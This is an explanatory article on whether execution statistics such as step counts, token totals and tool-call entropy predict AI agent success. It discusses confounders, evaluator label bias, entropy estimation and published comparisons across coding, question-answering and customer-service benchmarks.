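# Step counts, token use and tool-call entropy as indicators of AI agent success

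## What are execution statistics, and what are they used to show?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running programs or filling in web forms, and chooses each action based on what the last one returned. Execution statistics are numbers that a program can compute from the log of an attempt without judging the log's content, such as the number of steps, the amount of text the model processed, or how the agent spread its calls over the available tools. These numbers often correlate with success. Engineers use the correlation to predict which attempts will fail, researchers use it to explain what good agents do differently, and benchmark organisers have used it to argue that an automated evaluator treats agents fairly.

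### One run, from bug report to patch

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes how one agent fixed a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. One version of Django's floatformat function, which rounds numbers for display, dropped digits from high-precision decimals. The bug can be fixed by changing a single line, and it is among the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agent took 37 actions to browse the code, reproduce the bug, make one edit, check the result several times and submit its patch.

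The agent combined a language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, with a harness, SWE-agent. A harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, manages what the model reads and determines when the attempt ends. The model itself only produces text. When it writes a request to search the code for a function name, the harness runs the search and returns the matches. The request is a tool call, and one cycle of acting and receiving a result is a step. The model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. A run, which many authors call a trajectory, is one attempt by one agent at one task, together with the full log. "Agent" here always means the model and harness together. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working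 together.

Step counts from different studies may not be comparable, because studies define a step differently. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, treat a thought, the action that follows it and the action's result as one iteration. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts each of the three separately, so the same run can have about three times as many steps.

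Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the successful run with another attempt at the same bug, which used the same harness but an older model, GPT-4. That agent found the right file, edited it repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests, and failed after 36 actions. A reader can tell the two runs apart within a minute from their logs, but not from their step counts alone.

### Why people count instead of reading

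The counts are useful partly because they are easy to collect. Providers typically charge for language models by the token, so tokens are already being counted. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines fields for the name of each tool an agent uses and for the number of tokens the model reads and writes, so one script can process the logs of any agent that follows the standard. Reading the logs is much slower. Anthropic urges developers to do it but acknowledges that it takes a lot of time and does not scale. Its own sample evaluations track turns, tool calls and total tokens alongside the verdicts.

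Execution statistics can be computed without access to the inside of the model. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) presents this as a main advantage of its toolkit, which computes them from events that most agent software already records. One of these statistics is tool-call entropy, which is low when a single tool dominates a run and higher when the calls spread evenly over several. Arigbabu argues convincingly for measuring more than success. Three agents might answer a question correctly, one after a single search, one after many searches and one from memory without checking anything. All three would pass, though they differ in cost and in how far a user should trust their next answer.

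Arigbabu also calls these signals descriptive, not normative. Low tool-call entropy may mean that the agent sensibly kept to the one tool it needed, or that it failed to find an alternative. Prediction, explanation and auditing evaluators all go beyond description, so each needs an assumption that the log alone does not supply. They first need a record of which runs succeeded.

### Where the outcome label comes from

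The outcome label records whether a run succeeded. For coding tasks, it usually comes from tests. Once the agent has finished, the benchmark's software applies the agent's patch to the code and runs a test suite. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labels produced this way. In SWE-bench Verified, a patch passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Tests can still let a bad patch through. For one of the agents they studied, Bouzenia and Pradel counted a run as successful only if the patch passed the tests and a person confirmed that it was equivalent to the developer's own fix.

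Other tasks change something that a program can inspect afterwards. When an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, an end-state check looks for the reservation in the airline's database. Such a check does not examine how the agent reached that state. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes this point about tests for agents that operate a computer.

When no program can check whether an agent succeeded, people label the run. AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs that *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) uses to test automated judges, has expert labels for whether the agent succeeded and, separately, for whether it caused side effects or repeated actions needlessly. The separate labels help because an expert who could give only one might let annoyance at a rambling run affect their judgment of its result. Experts are expensive, so many developers instead use an evaluator, a language model that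 judges from the run or its result whether the agent succeeded.

The source of the label matters because a correlation between step count and success is hard to interpret if step count helped determine which runs were labelled successful. Sometimes the grading rules limit length explicitly. In one of Anthropic's sample evaluations, an agent handles a customer's refund, and one check caps the conversation at ten turns. If a run must pass every check, any run longer than ten turns fails, even if the customer got the refund. The rule itself then produces a correlation between long runs and failure.

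Medical researchers call the equivalent mistake incorporation bias, which occurs when the test being studied is part of the standard used to judge it. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of a study that asked how well scans detect a malfunctioning shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study took the surgeon's decision to operate as the truth, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, raise the same objection to AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. Unless the labels came from something other than the X-ray the system read, a high detection rate doesn't show that the system detects the disease. An evaluator that reads an agent's log is in much the same position as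 the surgeons. It bases its verdict on the same log from which an analyst counts the steps, and the log's length may sway that verdict either way.

An independent label can also be wrong. Anthropic mentions a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by further digits. If such errors are equally common in long and short runs, they weaken a real correlation between run length and success but do not create a false one. If they occur mainly in long runs, they can create a correlation or hide one.

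### Correlation, AUROC and confounders

Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise together, or when one tends to fall as the other rises. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Analysts record success as 1 and failure as 0, so the correlation between steps and success is negative exactly when failed runs took more steps on average, for example 40 steps compared with 25 for successful runs. Its strength depends largely on how much the two groups' step counts overlap.

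People who build failure predictors more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that in medicine, AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn patient scores higher on a test than a randomly drawn healthy person. For agents, it is the chance that a predictor scores a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, with half credit for a tie. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

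A small example shows how it works. Three failed runs took 40, 30 and 15 steps, and two successful runs took 20 and 10. Anyone who uses step count as the risk score can form six pairs of one failed and one successful run:

- The 40-step failure is longer than both successes, and so is the 30-step failure, which makes four correct pairs.
- The 15-step failure is longer than the 10-step success but shorter than the 20-step success, which makes one correct pair and one wrong one.

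Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the ordering, so it doesn't show how many steps should trigger an alarm. It can also change a lot depending on which runs the analyst includes in the pairs.

Suppose the 40-step and 30-step failures were attempts at a difficult bug and the other three runs were attempts at an easy one. Only the easy bug has both a success and a failure to compare. Its runs form two such pairs, of which the step count ranks one correctly and one incorrectly, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. Most of the step count's apparent predictive power came from the difference in difficulty between the two bugs. Task difficulty is a confounder here, something that influences both the statistic and the outcome and so makes them correlate. A hard bug takes longer to investigate, and more attempts at it fail. The calculation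 over all five runs is a pooled comparison, which mixes tasks, and the calculation for the easy bug alone is a within-task comparison. Mehtiyev and Assunção identify the agent as another confounder, since agents differ both in how long they work and in how often they succeed.

### What each use requires

Failure prediction is meant to save time and money, since an unsuccessful run can use a lot of both before anyone learns that it has failed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a reliable warning, an operator could stop the run, call in a person or change the agent's strategy. *AgentStop* (2026) applies the idea to agents on consumer devices to save energy. It trains a classifier on easily extracted features of labelled runs, then uses it to predict whether the agent is likely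 to succeed.

To guide an operator's decision, a statistic has to be available when the operator makes it. A run's final step count is known only once the run is over, so it can't guide decisions during that run. An operator choosing which tasks to attempt, or which to give to a stronger model, can use a statistic even if it is confounded by task difficulty, because difficulty is what the operator wants to learn from the step counts of earlier attempts. To decide whether to stop a run in progress, the operator needs a statistic that separates runs that will fail from runs that will succeed when the task and the agent are the same. Stopping must also be better than continuing. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an agent that has used 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget to explore a code base. Restarting discards the exploration and leaves 55,000 tokens, so it is worthwhile only if a new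 attempt with those tokens is more likely to succeed than continuing the current one.

Using execution statistics to explain success requires a causal claim, which a confounder would invalidate. Bouzenia and Pradel compare successful and failed runs partly to advise agent designers, and Mehtiyev and Assunção want to know which behaviours drive success. Advice such as "good agents take fewer steps" is useful only if taking fewer steps would make an agent succeed more often. The comparison therefore has to control for the task and the agent. Even then, the causation may run the other way. An agent that has misunderstood a bug will keep searching and editing for a long time, so the misunderstanding causes the long run. Lowering the step limit would shorten such failed runs without correcting the misunderstanding.

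Execution statistics are also used to check evaluators for bias. Language models that judge other models' answers can favour long answers over short ones of equal quality. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, defines a similar bias for agents, called trajectory-length bias, as a preference for the longer of two runs regardless of whether the extra steps add value. An obvious check is to correlate run statistics with success and see whether long runs do well. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, use this kind of evidence to argue that the evaluator in a competition for industrial-maintenance agents is unbiased.

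An evaluator is biased if its verdicts depend on some feature of a run, such as length, even among runs with the same true outcome. To detect length bias, an auditor needs to know the true outcomes from a source other than the evaluator and compare the evaluator's verdicts on long and short runs that did equally well. A correlation between length and the verdicts is not enough, because it could also reflect a real difference in success between long and short runs.

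Suppose a set of logs shows a negative correlation between steps and success. The failed runs may have gone off track and used extra steps, they may have been attempts at harder tasks, or they may have come from weaker agents. The evaluator that labelled the runs may also have marked down long logs. Each of these would produce a negative correlation, so how the correlation can safely be used depends on which of them caused it.

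## How are steps, tokens and tool-call entropy calculated?

### Steps

Agents can do different amounts of work in a single step. An agent might install a package, compile a program and start it with three separate shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), or it might chain all three into one command. The work is the same, but the first approach is logged as three steps and the second as one.

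Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DeployBench*, show how large this effect can be. Each of their 51 tasks gives the agent a research paper, the paper's code and a fresh cloud machine, and the agent has to get the code running. A hidden script then runs an experiment from the paper and checks the output. They tested five models in the same harness, OpenHands, and measured run length in three units: steps, shell commands, and sub-commands, which are the separate pieces of a chained command. The averages per task were:

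| Model | Success rate | Steps | Commands | Sub-commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 44.5 | 37.2 | 178.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 58.7 | 53.3 | 143.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 57.8 | 55.3 | 84.5 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 15.2 | 10.4 | 115.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 21.7 | 19.9 | 75.3 |

Counting sub-commands instead of commands can reverse which model had the longer runs. Gemini-3.1-Pro issued 55.3 commands per task, more than five times Grok-4.20's 10.4. But Grok's commands expand to 115.3 sub-commands, about a third more than Gemini's 84.5.

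Waiting for slow commands can also lengthen a log. The shell tool in OpenHands stops waiting for a command after a while unless the model sets a time limit. GPT-5.3-Codex set a limit on every call, while Gemini set one on 2% of its calls. Gemini's logs therefore contain many more of these timeouts, which make its runs look longer even though the agent did no extra work.

Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that run length does not predict success. They base this on DeepSeek and Gemini, which averaged 58.7 and 57.8 steps and both did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which averaged 44.5. But the two models with the shortest runs also had the lowest success rates, and across all five models the correlation between average steps and success rate is about 0.77, though five averages are very little evidence. Within each model, however, failed runs used more tokens than successful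 ones. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, averaged 2.69 million tokens on failed runs and 1.63 million on successful ones.

Even with an agreed definition of a step, the number of steps can differ from the number of tool calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one call to the model together with any tool calls it produces. Its dataset contains about 4,300 sessions from developers' everyday work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code made 1.01 tool calls per step and Codex made 1.34, so counting tool calls instead of steps makes Codex's runs look about a third longer relative to Claude Code's. Step counts also depend on where a run begins and ends. Half of the sessions contained a single user request, but the average was 9.2, so treating a whole session as one run may combine the steps of many tasks.

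Halving every count doesn't change the correlation coefficient or the AUROC. Patel and colleagues did this in their cost table because the competition logs they analysed recorded every API call (a request sent to the model) twice, once as a request and once as a response. But counting sub-commands instead of commands can change both measures, because the number of sub-commands per command varies from run to run.

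### Tokens

A token total combines different kinds of tokens. Input tokens are the text the model reads at each step, and output tokens are the text it writes. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) points out that output includes the model's reasoning, which some providers hide from users but still charge for. Most input tokens are cached, meaning the provider processed the same text at an earlier step and stored the result. Reading from the cache costs about a tenth of the normal input price.

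Zhu and colleagues' sessions used 54.9 billion input tokens, 95.7% of them from the cache, and 187 million output tokens. Even at a discounted price, cached tokens made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, while output tokens made up 11.2%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that a similar share of input, 96%, came from the cache for coding agents that fixed bugs requiring changes in several places. An agent's "total tokens" figure therefore mostly measures how much old text the model read again.

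Agents also differ in which tokens they log as input. The input-token field in Claude Code's logs excludes cached tokens, while the corresponding total in Codex's logs includes them. For a step in which the model reads 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, the median figures in the trace, Codex would record 119,875 input tokens and Claude Code's field would show at most 875. A script that treats the two fields as the same quantity would therefore report a very large difference between agents that had read the same number of tokens.

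Cached input dominates because the model keeps no memory of the run between calls. At every step the harness sends it the whole history again, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, describe for OpenHands. Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history. The model reads P tokens at step 1, P + a at step 2, and P + (i − 1)a at step i. Over n steps, the total is

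total input = nP + a·n(n − 1)/2

If the prompt is 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, a 10-step run uses 50,000 + 45,000 = 95,000 input tokens, and a 40-step run uses 200,000 + 780,000 = 980,000. The longer run has four times as many steps but more than ten times as many input tokens. Its input at the last step is only 44,000 tokens long, so about 95% of the 980,000 input tokens were repeats, close to the cached share that Zhu and colleagues measured.

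If each step adds about the same amount of text, this growth is quadratic, although Bai and colleagues call it exponential. For long runs, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. In Zhu and colleagues' data, steps that lengthened the history added an average of about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex.

Harnesses can slow the growth through compaction, which replaces the old history with a summary when it approaches the model's limit. Compaction happened in 9.7% of the sessions in the trace. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) distinguishes peak context, the largest prompt in any single call, from cumulative consumption, the sum over all calls. Compacting at a set threshold limits the peak, but the sum keeps rising as long as the agent keeps working. Reducing tokens does not always lower the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a case in which removing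 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

The formula relates tokens to steps only for runs with similar prompts and similar additions per step. Different agents can use very different numbers of tokens over a similar number of steps. In Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, the bug-fixing agent RepairAgent averaged 34 iterations and 220,000 tokens, while OpenHands averaged 29 iterations and 1.2 million tokens.

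### Why three correlations may be one finding

For a single agent, steps, API calls and tokens largely measure the same thing. If the harness calls the model once per step, the number of API calls equals the number of steps. The number of steps then determines total input, apart from differences in how much text each step adds. In *DeployBench*, average steps and average tokens correlate at about 0.95 across the five models.

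Patel and colleagues list steps, API calls and tokens as separate features that correlate with success, with coefficients of about −0.36, −0.36 and −0.39 respectively. These three results may not be independent evidence, because they would also appear if run length were the only thing related to success.

If tokens always rose with steps, both measures would rank runs in the same order and have the same AUROC. Their correlations with success could still differ, because token totals grow quadratically with steps. This gives the longest runs much more weight, so a few of them can largely determine the coefficient. In the competition's larger set of 2,196 runs, the tenth that used the most tokens accounted for 42.5% of all tokens sent to the model.

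Elapsed time is less closely tied to the other measures. In the same competition, questions that needed several agents working together took the longest, 203 seconds on average, but used only 63,000 input tokens. Questions about maintenance work orders took 145 seconds and used 244,000.

### Tool-call entropy

If tool i received a share p_i of a run's calls, the run's tool-call entropy in bits is

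H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose an agent calls a search tool four times, a file reader twice, and an editor and a test runner once each. Their shares of the eight calls are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Search contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits, reading contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, and editing and testing contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 each. The entropy is the sum, 1.75 bits. Eight calls to a single tool would give 0 bits, and two calls to each of four tools would give 2 bits.

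Tool-call entropy depends on how the harness divides work into tools, much as the step count depends on what counts as a step. An agent that searches, edits and tests only through the shell has an entropy of 0, because every call goes to the same tool. An agent that does the same work with dedicated tools has a higher entropy. In *DeployBench*, Gemini relied heavily on the shell, while DeepSeek made more use of OpenHands' own tools for reading and editing files. Differences in entropy between such agents may only reflect whether they use the shell or dedicated tools.

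Run length also limits entropy. A run of N calls can use at most N different tools, so with K tools available, H cannot exceed log₂ min(N, K). Arigbabu reports a tool entropy of exactly 2.000 bits for an agent that plans study courses, in each of two software frameworks. Every run called each of four tools once, which gives the maximum entropy for four calls, log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Arigbabu's action entropy also counts the model's final response as an action, so these runs have five different actions and the maximum entropy for five, log₂ 5, or 2.322 bits.

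Below the ceiling, chance lowers the measured entropy of short runs. Imagine an agent that picks each tool at random from four, with equal probability. Its true entropy, calculated from those probabilities, is 2 bits. Over four calls there are 256 equally likely sequences:

- 24 use every tool once and give 2 bits.
- 144 use three tools and give 1.5 bits.
- 36 use two tools twice each and give 1 bit.
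- 48 use one tool three times and another once, which gives 0.81 bits.
- 4 use a single tool and give 0 bits.

If an agent chooses among four tools at random, with equal probability, the measured entropy of its tool calls averages 1.32 bits over four calls. Over 50 calls, it averages about 1.96 bits, because chance differences between the tools mostly even out. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but its longer run appears to spread its calls more evenly. If failed runs are longer for any reason, this effect alone will tend to give them higher entropy. Patel and colleagues found that failed runs had both more steps and higher tool entropy, so the extra steps could explain at least part of the higher entropy.

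Dividing entropy by log₂ K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not stop it from varying with the number of calls. The agent in the example would score 0.66 over four calls and 0.98 over 50.

### Correcting for short runs

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy calculated from observed shares is, on average, never higher than the true entropy. For large samples the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N), where K is the number of categories. This figure is in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The Miller–Madow correction adds the estimated shortfall back:

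H_MM = H + (m − 1)/(2N ln 2)

Here m is the number of tools that appear in the run, following the version of the formula in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008). For the 50-call run, the correction adds 0.04 bits and brings the expected value to almost exactly 2. For the four-call run, it adds 0.31 bits on average, raising 1.32 to about 1.64, which closes less than half of the gap to 2. A short run often leaves out some of the tools, so m is too small. A run with a single call has m = 1 and gets no correction. The formula can also overshoot. If four calls go to four different tools, the corrected value is 2.54 bits, above the 2-bit maximum for four tools.

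*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) explains that Miller's original correction uses the known number of possible categories instead of the number observed. This works better in the four-tool example, where it gives an average of 1.87 bits, but it can fail badly for an agent with many tools that it hardly uses. Zhu and colleagues observed more than 80 distinct tools, but the three most used in each product received over 80% of the calls. With K = 80, the correction would add 5.7 bits to every run of ten calls, although the measured entropy of such a run cannot exceed 3.32 bits.

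The Miller–Madow correction is reliable only when there are many more calls than tools. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites a proof that if the sample grows only in proportion to the number of categories, the worst-case error stays above zero with or without the correction. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, applying the correction to sparse data produced negative estimates of mutual information, which cannot be negative.

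The correction also assumes that every call is an independent draw from the same fixed probabilities, which isn't true of agents. Bouzenia and Pradel found that exploring and searching made up half of OpenHands' actions in the first fifth of a run. In the last fifth, writing fixes, reproducing bugs and running tests made up three quarters. A run that ends early may have low entropy because the agent never reached the testing stage, and correcting for sample size can't account for the calls it would have made there. To compare runs of different lengths, an analyst can draw the same number of calls at random from each run and calculate the entropy of each sample. This removes the effect of sample size, but the longer run may still cover more stages of the work.

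### Other quantities called entropy

Tool-call entropy ignores the order of the calls, whereas transition entropy measures how predictable the next tool is from the current one. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) uses both to check whether simulated customers put an agent through a wide enough range of behaviour. It calculates transition entropy by counting how often each tool follows each other tool, finding the entropy of the next call for each current tool, dividing by log₂ K and averaging the results. An agent that alternates between searching and reading has a tool-call entropy of 1 bit, because each tool receives half the calls, but a transition entropy of 0, because the current tool always determines the next.

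Lu and colleagues pool the calls from many conversations before calculating these values, which can give a different result from averaging over runs. If an agent only searches in one run and only edits in an equally long one, each run has an entropy of 0, but the two pooled together have an entropy of 1 bit. Arigbabu's trajectory entropy treats each complete sequence of steps as one item and measures how varied those sequences are, so it needs several runs.

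A different quantity describes the model's uncertainty at a single step. Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, define it as

H(a_t | s_t) = −Σ P(a | s_t) log P(a | s_t)

where s_t is the situation at step t and P(a | s_t) is the probability that the agent takes action a there. They call this "tool entropy" too, which invites confusion. An agent that is certain of its next tool at every step, but uses four tools equally often over the run, has a tool-call entropy of 2 bits and a step entropy of 0 throughout. Step entropy also needs information that an ordinary log lacks, either the model's probabilities or repeated samples of its choice at the same point. Mao and colleagues found that most steps had low entropy and a few had much higher values. Their method tries several alternative actions at those few steps and uses a second model to judge which to pursue.

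Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. A single tool call can contain many tokens, including those in a file name or search phrase. If a model is very likely to search but could word the query in many ways, its token entropy can be high while its step entropy is low.

It may seem natural to add up the step entropies and read a high total as a low chance of success. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain why this does not work. The chain rule for entropy allows such a sum only if it includes the uncertainty in what the tools and environment return:

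H(actions and results) = Σ [H(action | history) + H(result | history, action)]

The rule fails if the results are left out. Suppose an agent runs a test that passes half the time at random, then submits its patch if the test passes and edits the code if it fails. The history determines the agent's choice at every step, so its action entropies add up to 0. But the sequence of actions still has an entropy of 1 bit, because it depends on the test result.

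Even the full sum measures how varied the runs could be, not whether they succeed. An agent that chooses at random among four equally good search commands at each of ten steps accumulates 20 bits and may succeed every time, while an agent that always deletes the wrong file accumulates none and always fails. The sum also never falls as steps are added, so it partly measures run length.

Replacing entropy with each step's probability of being correct does not solve the problem, because steps in the same run are not independent. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text commands. Over 20 steps, the probability that the whole run was correct was 0.13 higher than the product of the individual step probabilities.

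## Do failed runs take more steps and tokens than successful ones?

In most published comparisons, failed runs are longer on average than successful ones, from about 10% longer to more than ten times as long. The two exceptions are a test of function calling and one of customer service, though the customer service exception may not be real. Almost all of these comparisons pool runs. Some combine one agent's attempts at hundreds of tasks, while others also combine different models and harnesses, so a gap between failed and successful runs can mean different things.

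### Coding agents

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* covers three agents on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs. For each agent and benchmark, it compares the average length of all successful runs with that of all failed runs. Failed runs were longer in all six cases:

| Agent | Benchmark | Steps, successful runs | Steps, failed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
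| OpenHands | Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | +31.0% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | +82.5% |
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | +12.6% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | +18.5% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | +56.6% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | +50.7% |

Each row compares one agent's runs on the bugs it could fix with its runs on the bugs it couldn't, so the successful and failed runs involve different tasks.

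Successful and failed runs also overlap a great deal in length. The paper's means, standard deviations and numbers of runs imply a correlation between steps and success of −0.17 to −0.34, a little weaker than the −0.36 that Patel and colleagues found in their competition. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance in outcomes that step count explains, which is only about 3% to 11%. SWE-agent's longest run on each benchmark succeeded, and a 400-step limit would have stopped at least one successful run on each benchmark and no failed ones.

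Failed runs also vary more in length. For Prometheus on SWE-bench Lite, the standard deviation was 101 steps for failures and 35 for successes. The paper infers that there are two kinds of failure, one that ends fairly quickly and one that goes on unpredictably for a long time. If so, the average length of failed runs doesn't describe either kind very well.

The paper also suggests that agents whose successful runs are long, such as SWE-agent, have less extreme failures because they work in small steps, but its results give this little support. On SWE-bench Verified, Prometheus's successful runs were nearly as long as SWE-agent's, yet its failures were 50.7% longer than its successes, compared with 18.5% for SWE-agent. The gap also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenHands used the same model on both benchmarks, and its gap was more than twice as large on one as on the other.

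Bouzenia and Pradel had a much smaller sample of 40 runs from each of three agents, with about ten successes per agent. RepairAgent averaged 40 iterations in failed runs and 22 in successful ones. AutoCodeRover, which finds the faulty code, writes a patch and stops without testing it, averaged about six iterations whether it succeeded or failed. OpenHands' failed runs tended to take more iterations, but its successful runs used more input tokens. This is odd because longer runs normally use more input tokens, and the paper's summary lists OpenHands among the agents whose failures use many tokens. With only about ten successes, one or two runs in which the agent read very large files could account for the higher token use.

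### How token use relates to accuracy in coding

Bai and colleagues collected a far larger set of about 16,000 runs, using OpenHands with eight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times per task with each model. The task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. Even when the same model repeated the same task, the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases runs of one task differed by a factor of 30.

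Across tasks, higher token use went with lower accuracy in these runs, though the relation depends on the comparison. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

In comparisons between models, those that used more tokens generally solved more tasks, but there were large exceptions. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy, while GPT-5 did well with over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models kept roughly the same order of token use on the tasks they all solved and the tasks they all failed, so some models use more tokens than others whether or not they succeed.

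Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at the same task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The paper's introduction describes a decline at the highest cost, but its results section reports only the levelling off. The more expensive attempts involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which Bai and colleagues read as inefficient searching. Even so, the repeated attempts do not show the large gap that appears when different tasks are mixed. They do not support the conclusion, which the pooled runs alone might suggest, that using more tokens on a bug makes failure more likely.

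Human ratings of difficulty predict token use only weakly. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each task. Bai and colleagues compared the ranking of tasks by these estimates with their ranking by token use and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The models were not much better at predicting their own token use. When Bai and colleagues asked them to inspect a task and estimate its token use before starting, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low.

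### Answering questions and calling functions

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison beyond coding. Five models each attempted 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks, giving 250 runs per benchmark. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts from Wikipedia. GAIA's research questions may require searching the web or reading files. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions over several turns, and in τ²-Bench the agent handles customer-service requests.

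| Benchmark | Steps, successful runs | Steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| GAIA | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| BFCL | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 12.6 | 15.8 |

Failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones on the two question-answering benchmarks. On GAIA, 12% of failed runs took 16 steps or more, and no successful run did. BFCL is the exception, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its strict rule for ending a round.

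Every model attempted every task, so no model had an easier set. But the successful and failed runs still contain different mixes of models, which ranged from Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B succeeded least often and tended to stop early on difficult tasks. Its many short failures lower the average length of failed runs, so the gap between failed and successful runs could be wider for the other models than it appears in the table.

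The harness can change the gap in token use between failed and successful runs, even with the same model and tasks. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, without tools and in three harnesses. Without tools, wrong attempts used 2.2 times as many output tokens as correct ones. The ratio was 1.1 in the ZeroClaw harness, 3.3 in OpenCode and 11.9 in OpenClaw. Token records are incomplete for all three harnesses on this benchmark, so the exact ratios may be off, but the missing records would have to be very lopsided to explain a difference between 1.1 and 11.9.

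A few very long failures can produce a ratio like OpenClaw's. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenClaw with a different model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, on 587 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The 10% of attempts with the most output tokens accounted for 62.2% of all output and included no correct answers. In such data, the mean length of failed runs is a poor guide to the length of a typical one. Medians would be more informative, but most of these studies compare means.

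### Do failing customer-service agents give up early?

The best-known claim that failed runs can take fewer steps and tokens than successful ones comes from Braintrust, which sells software for analysing agent logs. Wang (2026), in *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, analysed 1,781 public runs covering six benchmarks, six models and five harnesses. On coding and web research, failed runs made more calls to the model and used more tokens than successful ones. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, which cover airlines, retail and telecom, failed runs made fewer calls, used fewer tokens and finished sooner. Wang concludes that failing coding agents keep trying without making progress, while failing customer-service agents give up, and recommends that operators flag unusually short customer-service runs.

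The evidence for this is weak, partly because the outcome labels may be wrong. The public logs had no success or failure labels, so Wang had GPT-4.1 read the runs and label them, except for GPT-4.1's own runs, which GPT-4o labeled. For customer service, the evaluator could not see the final state of the company's database and was instructed to count anything ambiguous or unverified as a failure. A short run gives an evaluator less to verify, so some short runs may have counted as failures even though the customer got what they asked for.

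A second problem is that agents differ, and the airline results show how serious this could be. Two agents used the Claude Code harness. The one with Gemini 3 Pro averaged 240,000 tokens and succeeded in all 38 runs, while the one with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 320,000 tokens and succeeded in 65% of 34 runs. Three other agents used GPT-4.1 and averaged only about 10,000 tokens. Their success rates ranged from 12% to 47%, over a combined 122 runs.

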